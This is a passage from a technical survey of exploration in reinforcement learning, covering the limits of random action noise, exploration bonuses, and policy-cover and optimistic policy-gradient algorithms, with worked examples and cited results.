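A rough calculation shows how much the assumption leaves out. Suppose the plain policy gradient has settled on leaving, and the probability of going on in room 1 falls as 1/*t*, as in a bandit. Over *t* episodes the agent then enters room 2 about log *t* times. If the probability of going on in each later room falls in inverse proportion to the number of visits there, the agent enters room 3 about log log *t* times and room 4 about log log log *t* times, apart from constant factors. For a billion episodes, log log log *t* is about 1.1. Under the bandit guarantee, applied room by room, the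 agent still tries every action in every room infinitely often in the limit, but it reaches the large reward only about once in a billion episodes.

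## Proofs about random action noise: exponential time, and when noise is enough

The guarantees for bandits fail in the corridor because the agent has to go on in several rooms within one episode. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the actions keeps the probability of going on above some minimum in every room, but the noise is independent at each step, so the probabilities still multiply. The time to find a reward that requires a long run of unusual actions therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run. Many tasks have no such reward, and simple noise is provably enough on some of them.

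### Twenty unlikely choices in a row

The earlier task of twenty binary choices is a chain of 20 steps where any error ends the episode. An agent that picks each action with equal probability reaches the reward at the end with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes.

Epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 takes a random action a tenth of the time, and with two actions, half of those are the greedy one. The agent therefore takes the non-greedy action with probability 0.05. If the greedy action is wrong at all 20 steps, the agent reaches the reward with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, which is 10²⁰ times lower than if it chose every action uniformly at random. At a billion episodes per second, the first success would take about three billion years on average.

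| Steps at which the greedy action is wrong | Chance of success per episode, ε = 0.1 | Average number of episodes until a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 53 |
| 2 | 0.00099 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 360,000 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.9 million |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 10²⁶ |

This kind of noise searches close to what the agent already does. With ε = 0.1, it does better than choosing each action with equal probability only if the greedy action is wrong at four steps or fewer. If the greedy action is wrong at *m* of the 20 steps, for *m* up to ten, the best ε gives the non-greedy action a probability of *m*/20, so ε = 0.1 is ideal for exactly one wrong step. Once ten or more steps are wrong, no ε does better than choosing each action with equal probability.

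### A learning agent on a chain

The table assumes a fixed greedy policy, but a real agent changes its policy as it learns. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) showed that learning does not help until the agent has found the reward. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of N states. Going left always works, while going right works with probability 1 − 1/N and otherwise moves the agent left. Only the state at the far right gives a reward, and an episode has N − 1 steps, so a single step to the left rules out a reward in that episode.

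The agent estimates action values by least squares from all its past data. Before the first reward, every reward in the data is zero, so every estimate is zero too. All actions then tie. Epsilon-greedy breaks the ties at random and softmax sampling gives equal values equal probabilities, so both choose with even odds whatever ε or the temperature is. The chance of reaching the reward in an episode is

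$$\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^{N-1}2^{-(N-1)}$$

and the expected wait is at least 2^(N−1) − 1 episodes. For 50 states it is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵.

The proof holds for any numerical features used in the value estimates, because no features can extract information from data without rewards. But it depends on the agent starting with equal estimates. A neural network with random initial weights seldom produces exact ties, and its greedy actions could by luck be better or worse than uniformly random ones.

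### Deep exploration

*Deep exploration* means taking several coordinated steps whose only benefit is what they let the agent learn later. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a task called deep-sea exploration. The agent starts in the top left cell of a grid with N rows and N columns, and at every step it moves down one row and either left or right. Each move to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. The bottom right cell holds a chest that is equally likely to contain a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. To open the chest, the agent must go right at every step. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, and the agent learns which one it is by trying either.

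The chest's average reward is zero and the way there carries a penalty, so an agent that maximises its expected reward stays away and never learns what the chest contains. Random noise helps little. Once the agent knows which action means "right" in a diagonal cell, its greedy choice there is to go left, and epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 goes right with probability 0.05. Osband and colleagues estimate that learning with random noise takes on the order of 2^N episodes, and the agent's preference for the unpenalised action can make it take much longer.

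An agent that takes an action only for its reward or for what it reveals immediately also fails. It tries an action in the first cell and learns which action moves right. Moving right again would incur a penalty and reveal nothing new about that cell, so the agent has no reason to do it, even though the useful information is further down the diagonal.

An optimistic agent, like R-MAX, assumes the best until its data show otherwise, so it expects treasure in the chest. It goes right wherever it knows how and guesses elsewhere. In each episode it learns the labels in at least one more diagonal cell, so it learns the best policy within N episodes. For N = 20, that is at most 20 episodes instead of a million.

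*Randomised value functions* achieve nearly the same result without always assuming the best. Before each episode, the agent draws one value function at random from those that are plausible given its data, and acts greedily on it throughout the episode. Half of the draws predict treasure, so the agent heads for the chest in about half of its episodes and learns the best policy within 2N episodes on average. It in effect tosses one coin per episode and acts on the result for all 20 steps, whereas an agent with random action noise tosses a new coin at every step.

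The 2014 version of the method computes values backwards from the last step and adds Gaussian noise to each estimate. With a separate entry for every state and action, the variance of the noise is σ²/(n + λσ²), where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, and σ and λ are settings. Rarely tried actions get the most noise. The noisy estimate for one step is part of the target for the step before it, so uncertainty about a distant state can raise the estimated value of the first move towards it. On the 50-state chain, Osband and colleagues found that the method learned the best policy in roughly 500 episodes. They gave it ten features whose combinations included the true optimal values. These features made learning easier after the first reward, but they would not have helped an agent with random action noise find that reward.

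### The myopic exploration gap

The chains are worst cases, so predicting how well noise will do on other tasks requires a quantity that depends on the task. Dann, Mansour and colleagues define one, the *myopic exploration gap*, in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022). They use "myopic" for random action noise, whereas Osband and colleagues use it for agents that look only for immediate information.

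Their algorithm keeps all its data, refits an estimate *f* of the action values by least squares before every episode, and then follows the greedy policy π^f with added noise. Call the resulting noisy policy expl(f). Suppose π^f is not optimal. To drop it, the agent does not have to find the best policy, only some better policy π′, and it has to visit the states and actions that π′ and π^f use often enough to tell them apart. The gap is the improvement from π^f to π′, divided by the square root of a factor *c* that measures how rarely the noisy policy makes those visits, for the choice of π′ and *c* that gives the largest result:

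$$\alpha(f)=\sup_{\pi',\,c\ge1}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt c}\left(V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi^f}(s_0)\right)$$

subject to, for every state *s*, action *a* and step *h*,

$$\mu_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\le c\,\mu_h^{\text{expl}(f)}(s,a),\qquad \mu_h^{\pi^f}(s,a)\le c\,\mu_h^{\text{expl}(f)}(s,a)$$

Here μ_h^π(s,a) is the probability that policy π is in state *s* at step *h* and takes action *a*. This form applies to environments small enough to write as a table. For larger ones, Dann and colleagues replace the visit probabilities with average squared errors of the value estimates. The factor *c* resembles the distribution mismatch coefficient, but the comparison policy can be any better policy, and visits caused by the noise also count.

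On the 20-step chain with ε = 0.1 and a greedy action that is wrong at every step, only policies that reach the end are better. The best of them always reaches it, while the noisy policy reaches it with probability 0.05²⁰. So *c* is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, and the gap is about 10⁻¹³. If the greedy action is wrong at only one step, *c* is 53 and the gap is 0.14. In both cases 1/α² is the average wait from the table above.

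Dann and colleagues prove that this holds generally, up to other factors. Let α be the smallest gap among a set of suboptimal value functions and *c* the largest factor among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of the first T episodes in which the algorithm uses any of these functions is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln c}{\alpha^2}\;H^2 d\;\ln\!\left(\frac{\bar N\ln T}{\delta}\right)$$

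where H is the number of steps in an episode, *d* measures how much there is to learn (in a table, about the number of states times the number of actions), and N̄ counts how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class closely. The theorem assumes that episode returns lie between 0 and 1, that the class contains the optimal action values, and that it stays closed under the algorithm's backward computation. For epsilon-greedy they also construct environments with S states in which the algorithm needs at least of order S/α² episodes. The dependence on α in the upper bound therefore cannot improve in general.

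In the worst case the gap is exponentially small. Epsilon-greedy takes each of A actions with probability at least ε/A, so any particular episode is at most (A/ε)^H times less likely under the noisy policy than under any other. It follows that

$$\alpha(f)\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2}\left(V^{*}(s_0)-V^{\pi^f}(s_0)\right)$$

For softmax sampling at temperature 1/β, e^(−β) replaces ε. Even in this worst case, if ε is tuned to the number of episodes T, regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than T, no faster than roughly T^((H+1)/(H+2)). At H = 20, the bound on average regret per episode shrinks as T^(−1/22), so halving it takes about four million times as many episodes.

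### Dynamics that make noise enough

The bound improves greatly if a wrong action does little lasting damage. If actions affect rewards but not the next state, the noisy policy visits every state as often as any other policy, and *c* is at most A/ε, however long the episode. Under the weaker assumption that the choice of action changes the probability of any next state by at most a factor δ_P, *c* is at most Aδ_P^H/ε. The table gives 1/α² for ε = 0.1, two actions and 20 steps. The policy's value is 1 below the best policy's, except in the second row, where the policy misses at least one small reward.

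| Environment | Lower bound on the gap | Resulting 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (ε/A)^(H/2) | 10²⁶ |
| Small reward of 1/(2H) every B = 4 steps towards the goal | (ε/A)^(B/2)/(2H) | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| Actions change next-state probabilities by at most 5% | √(ε/(A·δ_P^H)) | 53 |
| Actions do not affect the next state | √(ε/A) | 20 |

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, studied environments where actions matter but mistakes are easy to undo. Their agent acts uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps, learns action values from the data, and then acts greedily. An earlier theorem by Even-Dar and Mansour bounds the learning time of Q-learning, a standard value-based method, by a polynomial in the *covering length*. This is the number of steps the agent needs, from any starting point, to have at least a 1/2 probability of having tried every action in every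 state. Noise is therefore enough whenever the covering length is polynomial in the size of the problem.

Two chains of 21 states, numbered 0 to 20, show how much the covering length can vary. In both, one action moves the agent a step right. In the first chain, the other action moves it a step left, or leaves it in place at state 0, and a random walk takes 420 steps on average to get from state 0 to state 20. In the second chain, the other action sends the agent back to state 0, so a random walk has to move right 20 times in a row to reach state 20, which takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, about two million. A policy that always moves right crosses either chain in 20 steps, so a short path to the goal does not guarantee that random exploration will reach it quickly.

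Liu and Brunskill bound the covering length in terms of how often the random walk visits its rarest state in the long run and how narrow the bottlenecks between parts of the environment are. The visit frequency is favourable when actions are *locally symmetric*, meaning that the actions leading from one state to another match up one to one with actions leading back with the same probability. Most grid worlds satisfy this, but the chain of Agarwal and colleagues does not, because one action leads forward and three lead back.

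They also apply this more loosely to Atari games. Pong is roughly symmetric if the state includes only the angle at which the ball arrives, not its speed or position. In Montezuma's Revenge, death sends the player back to the start, as in the second chain. The argument agrees with the known difficulty of the two games for epsilon-greedy agents, but it simplifies both games and does not bound how long a neural network takes to learn the real ones.

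### Rewards that help and rewards that distract

Neither the covering length nor the bottlenecks depend on rewards, although practitioners know that frequent rewards make learning easier. The myopic exploration gap includes this effect, since the better policy π′ may be only slightly better. Dann and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent has just enough steps to reach a goal. With a reward only at the goal, the gap for many policies is ½(ε/A)^(H/2). If there is also a breadcrumb reward of 1/(2H) every B steps along the shortest path, any suboptimal policy can collect one more breadcrumb, or the goal, by changing at most B actions. The exponent in the gap then drops from H/2 to B/2, as in the second row of the table.

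A trail of small rewards that leads elsewhere has the opposite effect. The agent quickly learns to follow it into a far corner, and from there its greedy policy again has a gap of ½(ε/A)^(H/2). This is a longer version of the corridor example, where an early reward of 0.1 teaches the agent to leave.

*Potential-based shaping* adds intermediate rewards without changing the return of any policy, so in the tabular case it leaves the gap unchanged too. Yet it often speeds up learning. Dann and colleagues trace this to the initial value estimates, using a binary tree with one rewarding leaf. The shaped reward gives +1 for the first correct move and −1 for a later wrong one. If the estimates start at 0, epsilon-greedy learns in a number of episodes of order H/ε, because untried actions have higher estimates than those that have already given −1. If they start at −1, it needs exponentially many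 episodes. In the fast case, the exploration comes from optimistic estimates rather than random actions.

The learning time estimated from the gap can also be far too long. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes a small environment with a distracting reward far from the start. With uniform noise, T steps and A actions, the gap is A^(−T/2), which suggests a learning time of order A^T. The paper's measure, an effective horizon unrelated to 1/(1 − γ), gives T²A. For 20 steps and two actions, that is 800 instead of about a million. This is consistent with the lower bound of Dann and colleagues, which shows that some environments with a given gap are hard, not that all of them are. A tiny gap therefore does not prove that noise fails, although a large gap does guarantee that it works.

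### Linear-quadratic control

In one important problem with continuous actions, no method can beat simple noise by more than constant and logarithmic factors. *Linear-quadratic control* is a standard model for steering physical systems. The state *x* is a list of d_x numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the action *u* is a list of d_u numbers, such as forces. They evolve as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

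where w_t is a random disturbance, and the cost at each step is a quadratic function of *x* and *u*. The best controller has the form u = Kx. The agent does not know the matrices A and B.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, analyse an algorithm that estimates A and B by least squares, computes the best controller for those estimates, and adds Gaussian noise to its actions. It updates the estimates at intervals that double in length. Over T steps, its regret is of order

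$$\sqrt{d_u^2\,d_x\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better. Other researchers had conjectured that a cleverer method could reach logarithmic regret.

The disturbances provide much of the exploration. They push the state in every direction, so the agent learns the combined matrix A + BK, which governs the system under its current controller, without adding any noise. But it cannot learn A and B separately this way, because a system with matrices A − ΔK and B + Δ behaves identically under u = Kx. To distinguish the two systems, the agent needs actions that deviate from Kx, which it can produce by adding noise.

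The best amount of noise balances the cost of adding it against the cost of estimation error. Over τ steps, noise of variance σ² adds a cost of about τd_uσ² and leaves a squared estimation error of about d_xd_u/(σ²τ). A controller built on the estimates has an extra cost per step proportional to that error, which adds up to about d_xd_u/σ² over an interval of similar length. The total is smallest at σ² = √(d_x/τ), where it is of order d_u√(d_xτ).

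Unlike in the chains, a single pair of matrices describes the system everywhere. What the agent learns from small deviations near its current path also holds far from it, so the agent doesn't need to complete a long sequence of actions to learn about any part of the problem. But the algorithm has to start from a controller that keeps the system stable, and the guarantee doesn't cover finding one.

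A policy gradient method can reach the same growth rate in T without estimating A and B. In *Online Policy Gradient for Model Free Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators*, Cassel and Koren (2021) add a small random perturbation to the controller K, hold the perturbed controller for a number of steps that grows with log T, and record the cost of the last step. They estimate the gradient by averaging many perturbations, each weighted by its cost. This works partly because gradient domination rules out bad local optima among the controllers that keep the system stable. Also, the extra cost of a perturbation of size *r* grows only as r², so the agent can use perturbations large enough for their effect to be measured. The bound is polynomial but very loose, since it contains the 36th power of a constant that describes how hard the system is to stabilise.

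### Noise that persists for several steps

Cassel and Koren's perturbation lasts for many steps, and the same idea can make random exploration work on some chains. Under epsilon-greedy, every particular sequence of *k* exploratory actions has the same probability, (ε/A)^k. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) instead have the agent draw both a random action and a random duration *n* when it explores, then repeat the action for *n* steps. The probability of *n* is proportional to 1/n², a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which long durations are rare but not negligible.

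Suppose the same action is correct at every step of the 20-step chain and the greedy policy always chooses the other one. The agent reaches the reward if it explores at the first step, picks the correct action, and draws a duration of at least 20. With ε = 0.1, the first two happen with probability 0.05 and the third with probability 0.031, so the agent succeeds about once in 640 episodes, compared with once in 10²⁶ for ordinary epsilon-greedy. For a chain of N steps, the chance of a long enough run shrinks in proportion to 1/N rather than exponentially, so with 50 steps the agent still succeeds about once in 1,600 episodes.

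The shape of the distribution of run lengths matters. If each repetition continued with probability 1/2, a run of at least 20 would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁹, so long runs would again be exponentially unlikely. With a uniform distribution over a huge range, the agent would spend nearly all its time exploring. In a chain experiment by Dabney and colleagues, the heavy-tailed distribution gave the best compromise.

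Persistence relies on an action having much the same effect in neighbouring states. If the correct action alternates from step to step, the agent must draw a duration of 1 almost every time, and success becomes over 10,000 times less likely than under ordinary epsilon-greedy. Dabney and colleagues report this kind of weakness on a version of the deep-sea task in which the action labels vary between cells. Long runs can also waste time, such as by pushing the agent into a wall. In the same paper's tests on 57 Atari games, adding persistence to the strong value-based agent R2D2 reduced its average shortfall against human players from 0.102 to 0.077, with little loss on the easier games.

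### What carries over to policy gradient methods

Apart from Cassel and Koren's result, the guarantees for noise concern algorithms that learn action values or a model of the environment. The negative results apply more readily to policy gradient methods. The success probabilities on the 20-step chain depend only on how the agent draws its actions, so they hold for any learning rule. Osband and colleagues state that policy gradient methods also need exponentially many episodes on their chain. This happens with REINFORCE without a baseline because episodes without reward don't change the policy, so it keeps choosing each action with equal probability. Exact gradients do not remove the delay, since they also vanish on such chains.

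The upper bound of Dann and colleagues relies on the agent keeping all its data, so that one successful episode can change its behaviour permanently. After one success on the 20-step chain, an agent that fits a table of action values follows the successful path in every later episode, except when noise changes its actions. REINFORCE with even odds, a step size of 1 and batches of 1,000 episodes raises each logit by only 0.0005 after a single success. This raises the chance of another success by about 0.5%, and the algorithm then discards the batch. The bound also requires a fixed amount of noise, whereas a policy gradient method's action probabilities can approach zero during training.

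Favourable dynamics help policy gradients at the start. On the chain where a mistake sets the agent back only one step, a policy that picks each action with equal probability visits the far end often, so the mismatch coefficient is moderate and its gradient is informative. In Liu and Brunskill's method, the agent keeps acting at random until it has covered everything. By contrast, an on-policy learner changes its behaviour after every batch, and an early reward near the start can draw it away from the far end before it has learned much there.

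Persistent noise also complicates learning, because the repeated actions do not come from the policy that the agent is training. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each episode by its probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the noisy behaviour. For a policy with even odds on the 20-step chain, a successful run has probability about 10⁻⁶ under the policy and at least 0.0016 with persistent noise, so its weight is at most about 0.0006. The agent finds the reward over a thousand times more often, but each success counts proportionally less, so the average update still equals the exact gradient, which is nearly zero. To benefit from these extra successes, a policy gradient method has to make persistence part of the policy, as Cassel and Koren do by perturbing the controller itself, or learn from the successful episodes in some other way.

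## Proofs about exploration bonuses: what a guarantee needs and what heuristic bonuses lack

Unlike random action noise, an exploration bonus depends on what the agent has already tried, and it shrinks as the agent gathers more data about an action. In an environment small enough to represent in a table, an agent with a bonus of the right size provably learns a near-optimal policy from a polynomial amount of data. Practitioners add similar bonuses to policy gradient methods, but these lack properties the proof relies on. Some policy gradient algorithms do have those properties, but they need more data, memory or computation.

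### Optimism in a table

Take an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, in which the return is never above 1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, n(s,a), and records the average reward r̂ and the observed frequencies P̂ of the next states. Before each episode it computes values backward from the last step:

$$\bar Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{1,\;\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\bar V_{h+1}(s')+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\Big\},\qquad \bar V_h(s)=\max_a\bar Q_h(s,a)$$

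An action with a count of zero gets the maximum value of 1. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q̄ at every step, without random noise.

The constant *c* comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of *n* independent samples between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.001 this margin is 1.95/√n, which is 1.95 after one visit, 0.195 after 100 and 0.0195 after 10,000. After one visit the margin is wider than the whole range of returns, so the estimate stays at its cap of 1. The proof needs the margin to hold for every count and every action at once, which raises *c* to about 3.5 with 40 state-action pairs and a million episodes.

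With this bonus the estimates are *optimistic*, meaning that they never fall below the true optimal values. The proof works backward. All values are zero after the last step, so the claim holds there. If V̄ is at least the optimal value V* at step h + 1, then replacing V̄ by V* in the formula can only lower the result. Apart from the bonus, the formula is then an average of observed outcomes that differs from the true Q* by at most the bonus. Adding the bonus therefore makes the estimate at least Q*.

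Optimism limits regret, because the reward lost in an episode is at most the difference between the promised value V̄ and the value that the policy really has. This difference splits into one piece per step, each of which consists of the bonus and an estimation error no larger than the bonus. (The values V̄ themselves come from the data, so a simple proof has to enlarge the bonus by a factor of about √S at this point. Refined proofs avoid most of that.) An action that the agent tries N times in a state contributes at most

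$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{2c}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;4c\sqrt N$$

and since the visits to all pairs add up to HT over T episodes, the total is at most

$$R_T\;\le\;4c\sqrt{S\,A\,H\,T}$$

The average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√T, so running four times as many episodes halves it. Under the worst-case guarantee for epsilon-greedy at H = 20, halving it takes about four million times as many.

*Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) reports an earlier result that any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n loses the guarantee. For example, suppose one slot machine pays with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.53. In nearly one run in five, the better machine pays 50 times or fewer in its first 100 plays. With a bonus of 1/n, its estimate is then at most 0.51, below the other machine's 0.53, and the agent will probably never play it again. With a bonus of 1/√n, the estimate can be as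 high as 0.60, and the agent goes back to it.

The backward computation also produces deep exploration, like that of the optimistic agent in the deep-sea task, because the high value of an untried action raises the estimates of all the actions that lead to it.

The proof relies on three properties. The bonus is at least as large as the true estimation error. The agent carries the bonus backward through values that remain valid in states the current policy no longer visits. The agent also keeps its old data, or old policies that can collect such data again.

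### How practitioners compute bonuses

With camera images as states, nearly every count is 1, so practitioners need a substitute. *Pseudo-counts* come from a density model, which gives the probability ρ of observing a state. The algorithm updates the model with one more copy of the state and reads off the new probability ρ′. If the model behaved like a table with N visits among *n* observations, these two numbers would be N/n and (N+1)/(n+1). Solving for N gives

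$$N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A rise from 0.0010 to 0.0011, for example, means a pseudo-count of about 10 and a bonus of about 1/√10 = 0.32.

*Prediction-error bonuses* equal the size of a network's error when it predicts the next state from the current state and action. Familiar situations are easier to predict, so the bonus falls there. But where the outcome is truly random, the error never goes away, and the agent keeps collecting a bonus for something it can't learn.

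*Random network distillation* (RND) removes that problem by predicting a fixed function of the state. A network with random, frozen weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is the second network's squared error.

None of these quantities is guaranteed to exceed the error in the agent's value estimates. If a pseudo-count's density model treats an unfamiliar state as familiar, the bonus for that state is too small. RND has another problem, which appears even when its second network is a table with a separate output for each state. If each visit moves the state's output 1% of the way to the target, the squared error is multiplied by 0.99² per visit.

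| Visits | 1/√n | 1/n | RND in a table, relative to its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |

After about 120 visits, this bonus stays below 1/√n. Implementations commonly divide it by its recent spread, which stops it from vanishing but doesn't tie it to the estimation error. In a real network, training on one state also lowers the error in similar states that the agent has never seen.

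Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to compute confidence bounds efficiently for non-linear models such as neural networks. Even in the tabular setting, more than one bonus is valid. One based on Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the next state's value, so it is smaller where outcomes vary little, and it gives regret within logarithmic factors of the best possible. That variance is hard to estimate outside the tabular setting.

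The other two properties depend on the learning algorithm rather than the bonus. A method such as PPO adds the bonus to the rewards in its latest batch and carries it back to earlier steps within those episodes. This can help a great deal on a single corridor, where each new room gives a small bonus and one lucky action is enough to reach the next. But a state outside the batch contributes nothing to the update, however large its bonus. The density model or the second RND network records which states are familiar. Only the policy network stores how to reach the edge of the familiar region, and further training can overwrite that information.

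### How a shrinking bonus loses the frontier

For example, an agent might start in a room with two doors, each leading into a corridor of ten rooms. It earns a bonus of 1/√n on entering a room for the *n*th time. It has entered each of the first five rooms on the left 10,000 times and never reached the sixth, so a trip to the left now earns a total bonus of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. It has entered each of the ten rooms on the right 100 times, so a trip there earns 10 × 0.1 = 1.

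A policy gradient method shifts its probability to the right-hand door. The two trips give equal reward again only after the agent has entered each room on the right 40,000 times. By then, exact softmax gradient steps of size 1, taken once per episode, have cut the probability of the left door from one half to about 1 in 3,600. If the shared network has also drifted back to a 50% chance of continuing in each of the five left-hand rooms, the agent reaches the sixth room about once in 115,000 episodes. That unexplored room still has its full bonus, but the agent learns of the bonus only by getting there. An optimistic tabular agent would have included the sixth room's value in its estimate for the left door from the start, and would have returned as soon as it had tried everything in the right-hand corridor.

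Zhang and colleagues list this loss, known in the literature as detachment, among the faults of practical bonuses, along with the forgetting of learned behaviour. Their own bonus, MADE, is proportional to 1/√(N·B), where N is the total number of visits and B the number of recent ones. In the example, a left-hand room with 10,000 visits, one of them recent, gets a bonus of 0.01. A right-hand room with 40,000 visits, 1,000 of them recent, gets 0.00016. The left-hand bonus is about 60 times as large, whereas it would be only twice as large if it were based on total counts. MADE therefore draws the agent more strongly to neglected places once it samples them, but it does not restore the lost route. The convergence theorem for MADE assumes a planner that finds a nearly best policy for any given reward, and an accurate estimate of how often each policy visits each state, so it does not cover the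 part of the problem in which a policy gradient method fails.

### PC-PG: keeping old policies

The *policy cover–policy gradient* algorithm, PC-PG, stores every policy it has learned so that it can return to the states those policies reach. Agarwal and colleagues designed it for an agent that can restart only from one fixed state. It begins with a uniformly random policy and repeats four steps.

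1. Run each stored policy and record the features φ(s,a) of the states and actions it reaches. The average of all their visitation distributions is the policy cover.
2. Mark the poorly covered region. A pair (s,a) belongs to it if φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at least a threshold β, where Σ sums the average of φφᵀ over the stored policies and adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. Every pair in the region gets the same bonus of 1/(1 − γ), the largest return that any policy could earn, and every other pair gets none.
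3. Train a new policy on reward plus bonus with the natural policy gradient, starting from the cover. To do so, the agent picks a stored policy at random, follows it from the fixed starting state, hands over to the new policy at a random step, and records the return from there. In any state that has actions with a bonus, the new policy simply picks among those actions at random.
4. Add the new policy to the cover.

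In a table, φ has a single 1 for each state-action pair, and φᵀΣ⁻¹φ equals 1/(λ + n), where n is the total frequency with which the stored policies visit the pair. Suppose the bonus applies wherever n is below 1%. In the twenty-choice task, the random policy takes each option at the sixth choice in 1.6% of episodes and each option at the seventh in 0.8%, so the bonus begins at the seventh. The second policy learns to reach the seventh choice every time and acts at random from there, so the bonus then begins at the thirteenth. The third policy does the same from the thirteenth, and the bonus then begins at the nineteenth. The fourth policy reaches the nineteenth choice every time and collects the reward in a quarter of its episodes, compared with about one episode in a million for the random policy.

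PC-PG has all three properties from the tabular proof. Its bonus is as large as any return, so it outweighs any error in the poorly covered region. Its value estimates are valid in the states that some stored policy reaches, because training starts from those states. The stored policies can collect the data again at any time. With them, the algorithm builds the broad start distribution that the convergence theorems for policy gradients assume.

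The proof considers how often the new policy enters the poorly covered region. If it rarely does, nearly all of its value is real reward, and because of optimism it is close to the best policy. If it often does, it adds directions to Σ that earlier policies had missed. The number of new directions is limited with *d* features, so the probabilities of entering the region, summed over all N rounds, cannot exceed 2/β times a quantity of order *d* log N. After enough rounds, most policies must therefore be near-optimal.

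This gives a polynomial guarantee in tables and in *linear* environments, where the rewards and the next-state probabilities are linear functions of known features. The number of samples is of order

$$\frac{W^8\,\mathcal I^3\,\ln A}{\varepsilon^{11}(1-\gamma)^{15}}$$

where ε is the permitted error, W limits the size of the value estimate's weights and 𝓘 is the quantity of order *d* log N. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10²⁶ even if everything else equals 1. That is as many samples as the number of episodes epsilon-greedy needed on the 20-step chain. The difference lies in the growth. Doubling the effective horizon multiplies this bound by about 33,000, while doubling the chain squares epsilon-greedy's wait. The settings in the proof are just as cautious. With W = 10 they remove a bonus in a table only when the total visit frequency reaches four million, which takes at least four million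 stored policies.

The theorem still applies when the features don't describe the environment exactly, as long as the best linear fit on the cover also predicts well in the states that the comparison policy visits. If the squared prediction error there is ε_bias, the guarantee worsens by √(2Aε_bias)/(1 − γ). With four actions, an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 2.8 out of a maximum return of 10. In one example, one action earns 1/2 for certain and the other leads into a huge binary tree with meaningless features. PC-PG provably earns at least 1/2 − ε there. Agarwal and colleagues, who give the example, know of no such proof for Q-learning, which can overestimate the tree's value and pass that error back to the first decision.

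Their experiments replaced the linear model with neural networks and the natural gradient with PPO. This version also explored chains that PPO with RND forgot, although the theorem does not cover it.

Miani and colleagues separate exploration entirely from learning the task. Their algorithm gives a reward of 1 in poorly visited states and 0 everywhere else, learns a sequence of policies that each start from where the earlier ones lead, and outputs a distribution of start states that any later optimiser can use. They prove an upper bound on how often any policy, including the best one, can visit the states that remain poorly visited. REINFORCE converges from this start distribution without the assumption of broad coverage. Because the agent ignores the task's rewards while exploring, it also explores regions that those rewards would have ruled out.

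### Optimistic policy optimisation: keeping old data

Algorithms that store data instead of policies need far fewer samples. In 2020, Cai and colleagues and Efroni, Shani and colleagues combined the natural policy gradient update with the tabular argument. After each episode, their algorithms recompute optimistic values Q̄ from all the data so far and multiply each action's probability by exp(ηQ̄) in every state. Agarwal and colleagues class these algorithms as model-based, since storing all transitions amounts to storing an estimated model.

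Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, set out the regret of such methods as a sum of three terms:

$$\sum_{t,h}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a(\pi^*-\pi_t)(a|s_h)\,\bar Q_t(s_h,a)\Big]\;-\;\sum_{t,h}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\delta_t]\;+\;\sum_{t,h}\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[\delta_t]$$

Here δ_t is the amount by which Q̄ exceeds the true reward plus the true average of the next state's estimated value. Optimism ensures δ_t is never negative, so the middle term can't add regret. The last term is the usual sum of bonuses along the agent's path. The first term measures how much worse the policy is than the best actions, judged by Q̄. With rewards of at most 1 per step and the best step size, the exponential update keeps this term below H²√(2T ln A).

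The first term weights states by the *optimal* policy's visits, but the bound contains no distribution mismatch coefficient because the update happens in every state. In states the agent has never seen, the update uses the optimistic estimate in place of the missing value. The coefficient disappears for a similar reason in the natural policy gradient with exact values, but here the agent needs only estimates that err on the high side.

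Progress was slower in linear environments. COPOE, by Zanette and colleagues (2021), added data reuse to the policy cover of PC-PG and reduced the number of samples needed to reach error ε from order 1/ε¹¹ to order 1/ε³. The optimistic natural policy gradient of Liu and colleagues (2023) collects a fresh batch, fits an optimistic value function to it, and reuses the batch for several policy updates. It also works beyond linear models. Liu and colleagues report that it needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples, but Tan and colleagues argue that this leaves out the growing complexity of the policies, and that the general rate may well be 1/ε⁴.

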